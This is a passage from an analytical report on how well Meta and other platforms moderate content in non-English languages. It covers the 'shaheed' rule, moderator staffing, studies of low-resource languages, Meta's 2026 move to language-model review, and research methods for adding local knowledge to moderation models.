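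In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights groups welcomed BSR's report but disputed its finding about intent, describing Meta's removals as "constant and deliberate actions to censor" Palestinians. BSR's finding is not conclusive, because it rests on interviews and on data that Meta chose to share. However, the groups mostly cite the pattern of removals, which carelessness could also produce.

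### What "shaheed" means and what Meta's rule assumed

The Arabic word "shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr". Speakers can use it to glorify someone who died while committing an attack, but it is also a customary, respectful term for people who died serving their country or a cause, and for victims of violence or natural disasters. It is a personal name in some Muslim communities, and many other languages have borrowed it.

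"Shaheed" has several meanings, but Meta believed that it always constituted praise when used about people the company had designated as dangerous. It therefore removed any post that called such a person "shaheed", as MediaNama (2024) reports. The ban did not cover people Meta had not designated, such as earthquake victims. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

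In February 2023, after internal attempts to change the rule stalled, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice. In its March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the Board concluded that the rule restricted free expression disproportionately and recommended ending the blanket ban. It said Meta should remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, namely a picture of a weapon, a call to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. These invented posts about a listed person, X, show the difference.

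| Post | Use of the word | Old rule | Board's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shaheed X showed us the way. Pick up a rifle." | Praise and a call to arms | Remove | Remove |
| "The family of shaheed X will hold the funeral tomorrow." | News, with a customary title | Remove | Leave up |
| "The army has kept the body of shaheed X for six weeks. His family has a right to bury him." | A human rights complaint | Remove | Leave up |

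The old rule was therefore likely to remove posts by journalists, academics, human rights advocates and ordinary mourners who wrote in Arabic or another language that uses the word. Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta’s most-moderated word* quotes the Board's list of uses that the rule ignored, including "reporting and neutral commentary". But the Board inferred the scale of the loss. Nobody has published the share of removed posts that were neutral, or a breakdown by country or type of user.

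Meta's ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem. If software removes 100 posts that call a listed person "shaheed", and only 30 of them praise violence, annotators who apply the old rule correctly will still mark all 100 as violations. Measured precision will be 100%, even though only 30% of the removals serve the rule's purpose.

The new approach also has risks. CyberWell, a group that tracks online antisemitism, argues in *Shaheed* that it allows prohibited content to remain online. A post can glorify an attacker without mentioning a weapon, and a reviewer must then recognise the praise from its tone and context. The blanket ban needed little local knowledge because it treated every use alike. A rule that distinguishes mourning from glorification is fairer only if the people and software applying it can tell the two apart.

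### What Meta changed

Meta's response, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, reported early results from a trial of the narrower approach, which removes posts with "shaheed" only when they contain other violations or the Board's signals of violence. According to Meta, this approach caught the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately affecting speech. Meta did not give the number of posts it would have removed or missed under each approach.

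Meta (2025) gave its final account of BSR's 21 recommendations in December 2025. It counted 16 as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The 16 include four that it already considered complete when it first responded in 2022, and its definition of "complete" includes partly implementing what it had promised.

The most relevant change is a system Meta launched in November 2024, which identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritises it for moderators likely to understand it. This addresses one of the causes BSR suspected. Meta concluded from an internal assessment that such routing would make its moderation of the most severe Arabic content more precise. It said it expects fewer errors but published no error rates from before or after the launch. The system also depends on software recognising the dialect correctly, which is difficult in short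 posts.

By mid-2024, Meta no longer counted the recommendations on Hebrew classifiers and a dialect-specific Arabic classifier as unfinished. It also decided not to measure how common attacks on specific groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without that measurement, even Meta cannot tell whether the harmful content it misses affects Jews, Muslims or any other group more than others.

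### What case reports can establish about causes

Case reports can show that a moderation failure is possible, how serious it can become and sometimes which step went wrong. They cannot show how often moderation fails, or whether it fails more often in one country than another, because investigators choose cases where something has gone badly wrong. The table separates what the evidence establishes from what investigators or claimants infer.

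| Possible cause | Myanmar | Ethiopia | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and language software | Mixed font encodings existed; how many misses they caused is unknown | Cannot explain inaction on posts that users had reported | Lack of a working Hebrew classifier established; lower accuracy on Palestinian Arabic inferred |
| Ranking | Wide reach established; the contribution of ranking unknown | Argued by Amnesty and alleged in court | Reduced reach of reshared posts established; suppression aimed at Palestinians not established |
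| Staffing and review | Rejection of four valid reports established; reason unknown | Inaction on two reports alleged | Too few reviewers, according to Meta's staff; reviewers with the wrong dialect inferred |
| Rules and company priorities | Facebook admitted doing too little before 2018 | Worse treatment of African users alleged | Overbroad "shaheed" rule established; intent to discriminate not found |

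A causal link between a post and an act of violence is harder to establish than any of these. The UN mission regretted that Facebook could not provide Myanmar-specific data on hate speech, and wrote that how far posts had led to real-world violence still needed independent examination. In the Meareg case, the sequence of events and the comments make a connection plausible, but the men who killed him may have known who he was and where he lived without Facebook.

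The investigators with the best access were also the least independent. BSR saw internal data and interviewed Meta's staff, but Meta paid for both BSR assessments, and BSR warns that its report on Israel and Palestine is not an audit. Amnesty and the UN mission did not depend on Meta's money, but they had to infer much of what happened inside the company. Agreement between the two kinds of investigator is therefore useful evidence. In Myanmar, the UN mission and BSR both concluded that Facebook had done too little, although they differed on how much weight to give the company's role and conditions in the country.

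The causes also overlap. The lack of a Hebrew classifier was a technical gap, but Meta had chosen which languages to build classifiers for, and BSR does not explain that choice. A shortage of Burmese reviewers would also leave fewer reliable labels for training software. To separate these causes for a particular post, an investigator would need the classifier's score, the reviewer's language and decision, the rule in force and the number of people the ranking system showed the post to. Meta holds these records, and the petitioners in Kenya may be able to request some of them if their case goes to trial.

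## Company figures and accounts from moderators, users and staff

Companies know who reviews posts in each language and how often those reviewers make mistakes. Outsiders have to rely on legally required disclosures, leaks, and interviews with people who moderate, write or report posts. In 2026 Meta began replacing much of its human review with language models, so many older accounts describe a workforce that is now shrinking.

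### Moderators per language

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. X's report for autumn 2023, the source of the staffing figures for the simulated review queues, listed 2,294 people working in English, 81 in German, 52 in French, 41 in Portuguese, 20 in Spanish and 12 in Arabic. English had about eleven times as many moderators as the other five languages combined. English also had more tweets than those five combined, but probably not eleven times as many.

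Headcounts like these are rough, because a person listed under Arabic may understand only one or two dialects, and a person listed under English may also speak other languages. The law requires them only for the EU's official languages, so a platform can omit Swahili, Tamil or Quechua.

Africa has over 2,000 languages, but social media companies have few offices and minimal staff there, according to the abstract of *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*. They pay outside firms to recruit moderators instead. One of these firms, Sama, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from Nairobi until 2023. Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a former Sama moderator from Ethiopia, identified as Wabe, for *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. Wabe earned less than two dollars an hour and had 60 to 70 seconds for each decision, which allows about 440 decisions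 in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

Wabe had the local knowledge that moderation systems often lack. In January 2022 he opened a livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia and recognised some of the victims as friends from home. He told Hellerstein that his supervisor then refused him a five-minute break. This is one man's account, but it points to a drawback of recruiting moderators from a country at war. They understand the posts better than outsiders do, but are also more likely to see violence against people they know.

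### The leaked Facebook documents

In 2021, newspapers published internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the documents revealed how often the company's software for detecting terrorist content made mistakes. News reports at the time said the software incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

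The figure probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted were nonviolent, so its precision was 23%. Taken literally, it would mean that Facebook deleted most nonviolent posts in Arabic, which it plainly did not. As with hate speech in Kenya, precision can be as low as 23% even if the software seldom flags a harmless post, because harmful posts are so rare.

A precision of 23% is a good reason not to let software delete posts by itself. Judging whether the software was worse in Arabic than in English would also require its precision in English and the share of terrorist content in each language.

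According to another figure from the documents, reported by The New York Times, Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for time spent on classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North America had only about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete and left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The split covers only misinformation, and the company may have divided its spending on hate speech differently. Both figures are now at least five years old.

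### Studies of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Tamil

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, has studied how platforms moderate four languages that have little training data. Its comparison of the four, *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), draws on surveys of 562 social media users and on interviews.

The first study covered Maghrebi Arabic, a group of North African dialects with about 100 million speakers. The researchers interviewed content moderators, company representatives and digital rights advocates, held focus groups with influencers and frequent users, and ran an online survey, according to *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) by the Internet Society Foundation, which funded the research. CDT (2024) concluded that most American social media companies follow a global strategy, applying the same policies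 to everyone. CDT's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024), on the language also called Swahili, drew on a survey of 143 frequent users in Kenya and Tanzania and interviews with 23 people, including moderators and content creators. The third study covered Tamil, which has over 80 million speakers.

A recurring finding is that companies often assign moderators to dialects or cultures they do not know well. An industry practitioner described the same problem to Shahid and colleagues, involving Kenyan moderators and unfamiliar Swahili dialects. These two sources are not fully independent, because Mona Elswah worked on both projects. Better support comes from BSR, which had access to Meta's internal data and suspected the same problem with Palestinian Arabic.

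Dialect mismatches between moderators and posts are easy to overlook in a company's own figures. A company that sends a Moroccan post to an Egyptian moderator can truthfully report that an Arabic speaker reviewed it, even if the moderator misread the dialect.

According to Iyer (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, CDT found that inaccurate moderation of Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili had reduced trust in platforms and suppressed speech. Surveys and interviews are a good way to learn about trust but are less suited to measuring accuracy, because users may not know why a post disappeared and seldom see the harmful posts that a platform removed.

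In 2023, Farhana Shahid and Aditya Vashistha published interviews with 19 Bangladeshis whom Facebook had penalised for breaking its rules. The users felt that the platform's rules and their enforcement put Western norms first and erased minorities' ways of expressing themselves. Because the study included only penalised users, it shows how they saw Facebook's decisions but not how often those decisions were wrong.

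### Quechua and rules translated twice

Quechua is a family of languages with 9 to 10 million speakers, mostly in the Andes. CDT surveyed 161 Quechua-speaking social media users, mainly in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia, and interviewed 15 creators, activists, academics, moderators and company employees. About 85% of those surveyed had a university degree, so they are not typical of Quechua speakers. Thakur (2026), in *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, reanalysed the survey and interview data to study abuse of Quechua women.

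The interviewees said that companies write the rules in English and translate them into Spanish, and that moderators then have to adapt them to Quechua. A moderator told Thakur that many terms had no Quechua equivalent. For each one, the moderators had to write a report explaining why a Quechua expression was similar to a violation in Spanish and deserved the same treatment.

According to the same interviews, the company looked for individual hateful words, but hatred in Indigenous languages usually takes a whole phrase. One comment Thakur collected accuses a creator of talking nonsense in Quechua "with a dog's mouth", an insult meaning that the speaker is not credible. A list of banned words would miss this comment unless it included "dog" or "mouth", and then it would also flag harmless comments about pets.

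Creators said that filters catch abusive words in Spanish and English but miss them in Quechua. Thakur collected 28,625 comments on videos that six women had posted in 2025. About 30% of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua. A classifier trained on English and Spanish examples flagged 15.3% of all the comments as gender-based abuse. Thakur doubted that the classifier worked in Quechua, so a second analysis covered only the Spanish and English comments and required higher confidence. The share flagged fell to 5.9%.

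Even that figure is uncertain. Nearly all the remaining flags were for "misogynistic threats", and most of those comments asked where the creator lived or was at the moment. Such a question from a stranger can be frightening, but some who asked may have been harmless fans. The study supports the creators' reports of abuse, but it has no data on comments that the platforms had already removed, so it cannot confirm that platforms miss more abuse in Quechua than in Spanish. To test that, someone would need to label a sample of comments in both languages before the platforms acted on them.

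### Deepfakes in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh

Deepfakes are pictures, videos or recordings of real people, fabricated or altered with AI. For *Deepfakes in the Global South*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2026) held online workshops in 2025 with 15 people in Sri Lanka, 22 in India and 12 in Bangladesh. The participants included journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and activists.

In the Sri Lankan workshop, a technologist showed that manipulated political content in Sinhala had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar English content had disappeared within hours. The Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026) introduces the paper by Gamage and colleagues as documenting this difference for South Asian languages generally. The evidence is weaker than that description suggests,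 because although Gamage and colleagues say that participants in all three workshops described similar experiences, they give details only of the Sri Lankan comparison, and they call the English content only "superficially similar". A proper test would be to report matched videos in both languages to the platform at the same time and record how long each stayed up.

Other accounts describe what happens after someone recognises a harmful post. An Indian fact-checker submitted forensic evidence that election content was synthetic and received automated rejections citing insufficient evidence. A Bangladeshi lawyer could not find anyone at the platforms to whom a victim could complain. As with the rejected reports in Myanmar, better detection software alone would not have helped either of them.

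### Appeals to the Oversight Board

Users who exhaust Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to take their case. In *Platform Oversight in Practice*, Chala (2026) analysed 147 of the Board's decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found that language affected the procedure but not the outcome.

The Board mainly handles cases through short summary decisions and full reviews by a panel. Summary decisions cover cases where Meta admits a mistake and reverses its decision after the Board raises the case. They made up 49% of the cases that Chala classed as English and 28% of the others. Among 72 full reviews with a clear result, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of the English cases and 73% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

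Only 18 of the 93 cases in Chala's English group are known to be in English. The decisions in the other 75 do not state the language of the post, and Chala counted them all as English. Chala argues that this makes the results conservative, because many of the 75 probably involve other languages, and including them should shrink any difference between the groups.

That argument holds only if short and long decisions are equally likely to mention the language. Summary decisions have less room for such details. If they omit the language more often, the coding method would put more of them in the English group and create a difference where none exists. Even if all 18 known English cases were among the group's roughly 46 summary decisions, the other 28 or so would have no stated language. The finding about procedure is therefore tentative.

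The finding about outcomes depends less on this choice, since Chala reports that it holds under other ways of coding the language. But with only 72 cases, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points would probably not have been statistically significant. The Board may treat languages equally, or it may treat them somewhat differently, by too little to detect in so few cases.

If Meta does reverse itself less often in other languages, its staff may be slower to recognise their mistakes in those languages, or the Board may choose harder cases from them. A summary decision corrects a mistake quickly, but a full review gives detailed reasons and can lead to changes in the rules, so a summary decision is not clearly better for the user.

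None of these rates measures how often Meta makes mistakes in a language, because the Board selects a tiny share of appeals. Over two thirds of appeals in 2021 also came from the Global North, according to an analysis by Wong and Floridi that Chala cites. The Board partly makes up for this by choosing more cases from elsewhere. Of the 147 cases, 80 concern the Global South, 45 the Global North and 22 both.

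### Meta moves review to language models

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these as tools built on large language models, and reports that the company would rely less on contractors such as Accenture. In its announcement, Meta said that people would still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the riskiest decisions, such as the final ruling when a user appeals against losing an account. Meta promised to give AI the leading role only where AI had consistently outperformed existing methods.

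In June, Hutchinson (2026), citing Axios, reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of Meta's content review. The 90% was the share of the review workload that Meta wanted AI to handle by the end of the year, and only for certain content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In the spring, Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC, an international network of digital rights groups, reports in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the cuts included staff on the teams that deal with hate speech, harassment and disinformation.

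Meta claims to cover the languages of 98% of people online. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, describe this as covering 98% of languages, but that does not follow, because a few hundred large languages could reach 98% of people and leave out thousands of small ones. With roughly six billion people online, the remaining 2% is about 120 million people.

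Meta's 98% figure may also include people whose first language its systems do not cover. Many Quechua speakers also speak Spanish, so if Meta counts anyone who speaks at least one covered language, it includes them even if its systems cannot process Quechua at all. Meta does not explain how it counted, or how well a system must work in a language for Meta to consider that language covered.

Meta also says the systems understand regional slang, code words and cultural nuance. Its only example is a fake sporting goods shop, which a system recognised from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In Meta's early results, the systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. They also found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of accounts impersonating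 celebrities and other public figures by 80%. These are substantial improvements, but a fake login page works much the same everywhere. Meta gives no comparable result for hate speech or incitement, where local context matters more.

Aswad and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, welcomed the plan. They wrote that it could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in languages with little data, and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, can be biased, and may not keep up with a sudden crisis. They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the systems perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

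### What Meta's staff said in November

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was going badly. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their accounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* and quotes one employee who called it "really a mess". The employees said the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to get a complicated case to someone who could fix it, even for people who knew somebody at Meta.

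The layoffs left some groups as "skeleton teams", but summaries of the Guardian's report give different numbers. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two thirds, which would leave as little as one third of their staff.

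The bdnews24 article also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Meta may have taken down more accounts, or more people may have heard of the group and reported to it. The count does not separate mistakes from justified takedowns, and the 2026 figure starts more than two months before Meta's announcement.

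Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It called claims of politically motivated enforcement baseless and pointed out that users can appeal.

The employees' accounts are useful because they describe problems that an accuracy test would not detect, such as disbanded teams and appeals that have no effect. But the employees are anonymous, they may have seen mainly the cases that went wrong, and some may resent the layoffs. Their statement about languages is also general, and the summaries name no language in which the systems do worse and give no examples of posts.

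### Why Meta's averages do not settle the dispute

The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a test set, 900 of them in languages with plenty of training data and 100 in other languages. The numbers below are invented, but they produce exactly the average Meta reported.

| | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with plenty of data | 900 | 720 | −20% |
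| Other languages | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| All languages | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

A language model could instead improve moderation where a company has almost no competent reviewers, even if the model is not very good. A model trained on some Quechua may judge a Quechua comment better than a moderator who speaks only Spanish. But outperforming such reviewers would be little evidence that the moderation is good.

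The broader figure in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) has a similar problem. The report says Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a share of everything people posted, not of what Meta removed, so it doesn't show what proportion of removals were correct. If people posted 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million.

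The average could also hide a high error rate in a small language. If language $l$ accounts for a share $w_l$ of all content, and Meta wrongly removes a share $e_l$ of the content in that language, the overall rate is

$$E=\sum_l w_l e_l,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_l\le \frac{E}{w_l}.$$

With $E$ at 0.1%, Meta could wrongly remove up to 10% of the posts in a language that makes up 1% of the content. Nothing suggests that the rate is that high anywhere, but the published figure does not rule it out.

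Meta gave no error rates for individual languages in its March announcement, integrity report or November reply. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the new systems have narrowed or widened the gap between languages. EU law requires separate accuracy figures for languages such as Polish and Greek, but not for most of the languages covered in the interview studies or used in the conflicts that have caused the most concern.

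The rates would also need to be measured against reliable judgments. Meta tests its systems by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers do not know that a Kenyan song title has become an insult, a model that misses the insult will match their decisions and be scored as correct.

The Oversight Board may be able to supply some of the missing evidence. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, announced the Board's study of moderation by language models. The Board has asked the public for research on languages with little data and for ways to audit such systems. Meta has given the Board early access to its new system for the study, but the access is confidential, so the Board may not be free to publish what it learns about error rates.

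## Trials of local data and local judgement in moderation models

Researchers have tried several ways to give moderation systems the local knowledge that moderators and users find missing. Some add it to the training data, some let the model look it up, and others change how the system combines annotators' judgements. The simplest method is to name a country in the prompt. Most of the trials are small, and few measure both wrongful flags and missed harm.

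### Borrowing training data from other languages

A company with no labelled posts in Malay can pay people to label some, or it can train a model on Indonesian posts and hope it also works on Malay. For *When Does Hate Transfer?*, researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B, an older open model from Meta, on hate speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. Where they had enough data, they used about 9,000 training posts per language, half of them hateful, so that no language would look like a better source just because it had more data.

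Models trained on local data usually did best, and models trained on another language could do much worse. The model trained on English had a macro F1 score of 69 in German and 74 in Spanish, while models trained on those languages scored 90. The Chinese model scored 38 in Arabic, where random guessing would have scored about 50. But some models did very well in other languages. The Urdu model scored 85 in Hindi and 79 in Bengali, and it often did better in these languages than models trained on them.

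The researchers then trained models on several languages at once: on all the data, on an equal number of posts from each language, and on groups of languages that had transferred well to each other. These are some of the macro F1 scores:

| | One source language | All data pooled | Equal shares pooled | Group of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
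| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

The first column seems to show the best single source, since its Hindi and Bengali figures match those of the Urdu model. Training on all the languages together helped English and Spanish but lowered Persian and Malay by 16 points each. Persian had only about 2,000 training posts, so the other languages outweighed it, but giving each language an equal share of the training data recovered just 3 of the 16 points. A company that trained one model on all its data could therefore improve moderation for its largest languages while making it worse for smaller ones.

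Training on groups of languages never lowered a score and raised it by about three points on average. Persian did well when grouped with Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, and Hindi did well with Urdu and Bengali. This result is partly circular, because the researchers chose the groups after looking at the same transfer scores. They found similar patterns with two of Google's Gemma models, which suggests that the groups reflect the data more than the choice of model.

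Of the factors measured, similarity between the languages predicted transfer best (a rank correlation of 0.46), followed by overlap in the years when the posts were collected (0.35). A difference in dataset size mattered little (−0.19). These correlations cover 182 pairs of languages, but the pairs come from only 14 datasets, so they provide less evidence than 182 independent pairs would. The researchers hypothesize that shared culture also helps, since Indonesian transferred well to Persian although the languages are unrelated. However, two datasets could also match because both contain a lot of religious hate.

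Models trained on one language could detect open abuse even in a distant one. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult. The Spanish model caught crude insults against feminists in Chinese, but it missed a post that disparaged women by alluding to a Tang dynasty emperor ruined by his consort's family. A Korean model did much better on such allusions. Data borrowed from another language is least reliable for the posts that depend most on local social context. It also saves less money than it seems to, because the company still needs labelled local posts to test whether the borrowed data worked.

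### Data that communities help to build

When people collect local data, the search terms they choose, the rules they write and the way they apply those rules all affect what a model learns. Two projects gave much of this work to people who knew the abuse at first hand.

Uli is a browser tool from India that hides abusive text from people who install it. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues collected tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English as its training data (*The Uli Dataset*, 2023). They treated Indian English as a separate variety at the suggestion of activists. AfriHate, a collection by Muhammad and colleagues of tweets in 15 African languages, covers hate and abuse more broadly.

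| | Uli | AfriHate |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | Slurs from activists and researchers, plus accounts known for sending or receiving abuse | Words from native speakers, from influencers' followers and from existing lists |
| Rules | Four team members of marginalised genders, over three months | The research team |
| Labels | 16 activists and researchers | 3 to 11 trained native speakers per language |

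The influencers' followers sent in words through an anonymous form, which gave the AfriHate team a wider vocabulary than a few experts would have provided. In Hausa, even searches with good local keywords returned mostly harmless tweets, because many of the words are insults in only part of Nigeria. The team therefore had native speakers pick out likely abuse before the main labelling began. It also had to build its own language-identification software, since existing tools often failed on African social media posts.

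Uli's annotators first worked in pairs, labelling a hundred posts and discussing their disagreements. The team learned that each annotator imagined a context when a post came without one. It therefore split its main question in two, asking whether the post would be gendered abuse if it was aimed at a person of marginalised gender, and whether it would still be gendered abuse if it was not. At least one annotator gave different answers to the two questions for 6,058 of about 23,000 posts, so the judgement often depended on the recipient. The annotators could not identify the recipient because the team had replaced all usernames with a placeholder.

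The activists did not reach consensus on the labels despite their direct experience of abuse. On the question about posts aimed at a person of marginalised gender, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.26 in English, 0.31 in Hindi and 0.41 in Tamil. Most posts, including 79% of the English ones, had only one annotator each. A classifier trained on these posts and tested on the others had macro F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.85 on the same question. Arora and colleagues did not train a second classifier on ordinary crowdworkers' labels, so their results do not show how much the activists' knowledge helped. They cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem in which classifiers trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels.

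Data built for one purpose can also cause emergent bias when a company uses it for another. People consulted about Uli said it was acceptable for the tool to hide too much when filtering some kinds of speech, such as hate speech. If Uli hides a harmless post, only the person who asked for protection misses it, but a platform that used the same labels to delete posts would remove it for everyone.

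The work is also expensive. AfriHate's team had to recruit and train its own annotators because the usual crowdwork sites have few who speak African languages. Arora and colleagues doubt they could have assembled a similar team for ten languages.

Documenting a dataset helps later users see whose judgement it reflects. Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the 1996 paper on emergent bias, proposed data statements with Emily Bender in 2018. These describe the language variety in a dataset, why its builders chose the texts, and who wrote and labelled them. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same year, record similar information, as well as the dataset's suitable uses and who maintains it.

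Arora and colleagues report much of this for Uli, including that most annotators came from large cities and that some were Dalit, trans or Muslim. They also released each annotator's labels. A company could learn from such records that a dataset had no rural Tamil speakers among its annotators, for example, but it would still have to find people from that group to label posts.

### Giving a model passages from minority communities

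In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then use knowledge that its training data lacked, and developers can update the collection without retraining the model. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried this with Hindus, the largest religious minority in Bangladesh, and Chakmas, the country's largest Indigenous ethnic minority.

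They studied "insensitive speech", which belittles or misrepresents a minority's beliefs or experience without being openly hostile. For a month in late 2024, 11 members of each community shared examples in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, especially posts that platforms or acquaintances from the majority had dismissed as harmless. They also explained what was wrong with each example, drawing on scripture, human rights documents or their own lives. The two communities produced 132 examples with explanations, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group.

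Mod-Guide splits the collection into short chunks and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user enters a draft post, the software finds the two chunks closest to it in meaning and passes them to GPT-4, a now-obsolete model, which writes feedback in Bengali. The user can choose whether the model responds as a teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector. Mod-Guide only advises writers and does not remove anything.

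One test post told people who wanted the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most Chakmas live, that they did not realise how little they knew. Without the retrieved passages, GPT-4 classified the post as not hateful, hurtful or insensitive. With them, it described the post as potentially "dismissive or condescending", which an expert from the Chakma community considered more accurate. The area has a long history of militarisation and displacement, and the passages could supply some of that background.

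The expert for the Hindu community found most answers somewhat correct with and without retrieval, but found GPT-4's answers shallower without it. Retrieval did not always help. One post used a term for ethnic minorities that they find offensive and a vulgar expression aimed at Indigenous women. GPT-4 commented only on the term for ethnic minorities, with or without retrieval.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. Das and colleagues took the test posts from the same collection that the system searched, so it could often look up an explanation of the very post it was judging. They also tested only posts that a participant had found insensitive, so a system that flagged everything would have done well, and the trial did not measure wrongful flagging. Only two experts checked the answers, each for ten posts. A statistical test confirmed that retrieval changed GPT-4's answers,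 but adding text to a prompt nearly always changes the answers, so this result does not show that retrieval improved them.

In a separate study, 15 people chose the most useful of the five roles' answers. Their choices differed between ethnic Bengalis and Indigenous participants (p = 0.01) but not detectably between religions. The study did not test the effect of retrieval, and with so few people it could easily have missed a real difference between religions. A stronger trial would use new posts, including harmless ones about idols, the army and the other topics in the collection.

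### Predicting annotators separately

A majority vote discards dissenting answers, and its outcome can depend on how ties are broken. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of AfriHate's languages, the "hate" label took priority when four annotators split two to two. This rule makes missed harm less likely but risks more wrongful flags.

A multi-annotator model keeps the disagreement between annotators. In a common design, one shared network processes the post and a separate output predicts each annotator's answer. This is hard to do with large datasets. One English hate speech dataset had more than 8,000 annotators, each of whom would need a separate output. In a dataset about emotions, some annotators had labelled as few as three posts, far too few to learn how a person judges.

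Belay and colleagues measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the posts both have labelled, then group those who tend to agree. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, this sorted 11 annotators into three groups. The model then predicts one answer per group. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotion and sentiment, such models performed better than ones trained on majority labels or on each annotator separately. But the researchers scored the models on how well they predicted the majority vote, so the higher scores do not show that minority views had more influence on the outcome.

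Jury learning, proposed by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues in 2022, lets a company decide whose views count. A model predicts how individual annotators would label a post, using data about them such as their gender, race and politics. The company chooses the make-up of a jury, and the jurors' predicted votes determine the verdict.

Suppose a post contains an Australian slur, and the model predicts that 80% of Australian annotators but only 30% of American ones would call it hateful. If a share $w$ of the jury is Australian, the expected share of votes to flag the post is

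$$0.8w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.5w.$$

The expected share of votes for removal is above one half if more than 40% of the jurors are Australian. With three Australians on a jury of twelve, the expected result is 5.1 votes for removal and the post stays up. With six, it is 6.6 votes and the post comes down. The post and the predictions about each group are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the makeup of the jury. Under a majority vote of annotators, that choice would have been hidden in how the annotators were recruited.

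Individual jurors can still vote differently from most of their group. If the twelve vote independently with these probabilities, a jury of six Australians and six Americans will reach seven or more votes to flag only 53% of the time. Averaging over many simulated juries makes the verdict stable but cannot correct a poor prediction of how Australians judge.

Demographic labels are a weak basis for such predictions. In D3CODE, ratings varied far more between individuals than between countries, and Maurer and colleagues found no annotator characteristic that predicted ratings consistently. A model that assigned every Egyptian juror the average Egyptian view would stereotype them. Grouping annotators by their answers avoids this problem and needs only anonymous ID numbers. But if nobody knows who is in each group, a company cannot use these groups to ensure that the targets of a slur have a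 say.

### Naming the country in the prompt

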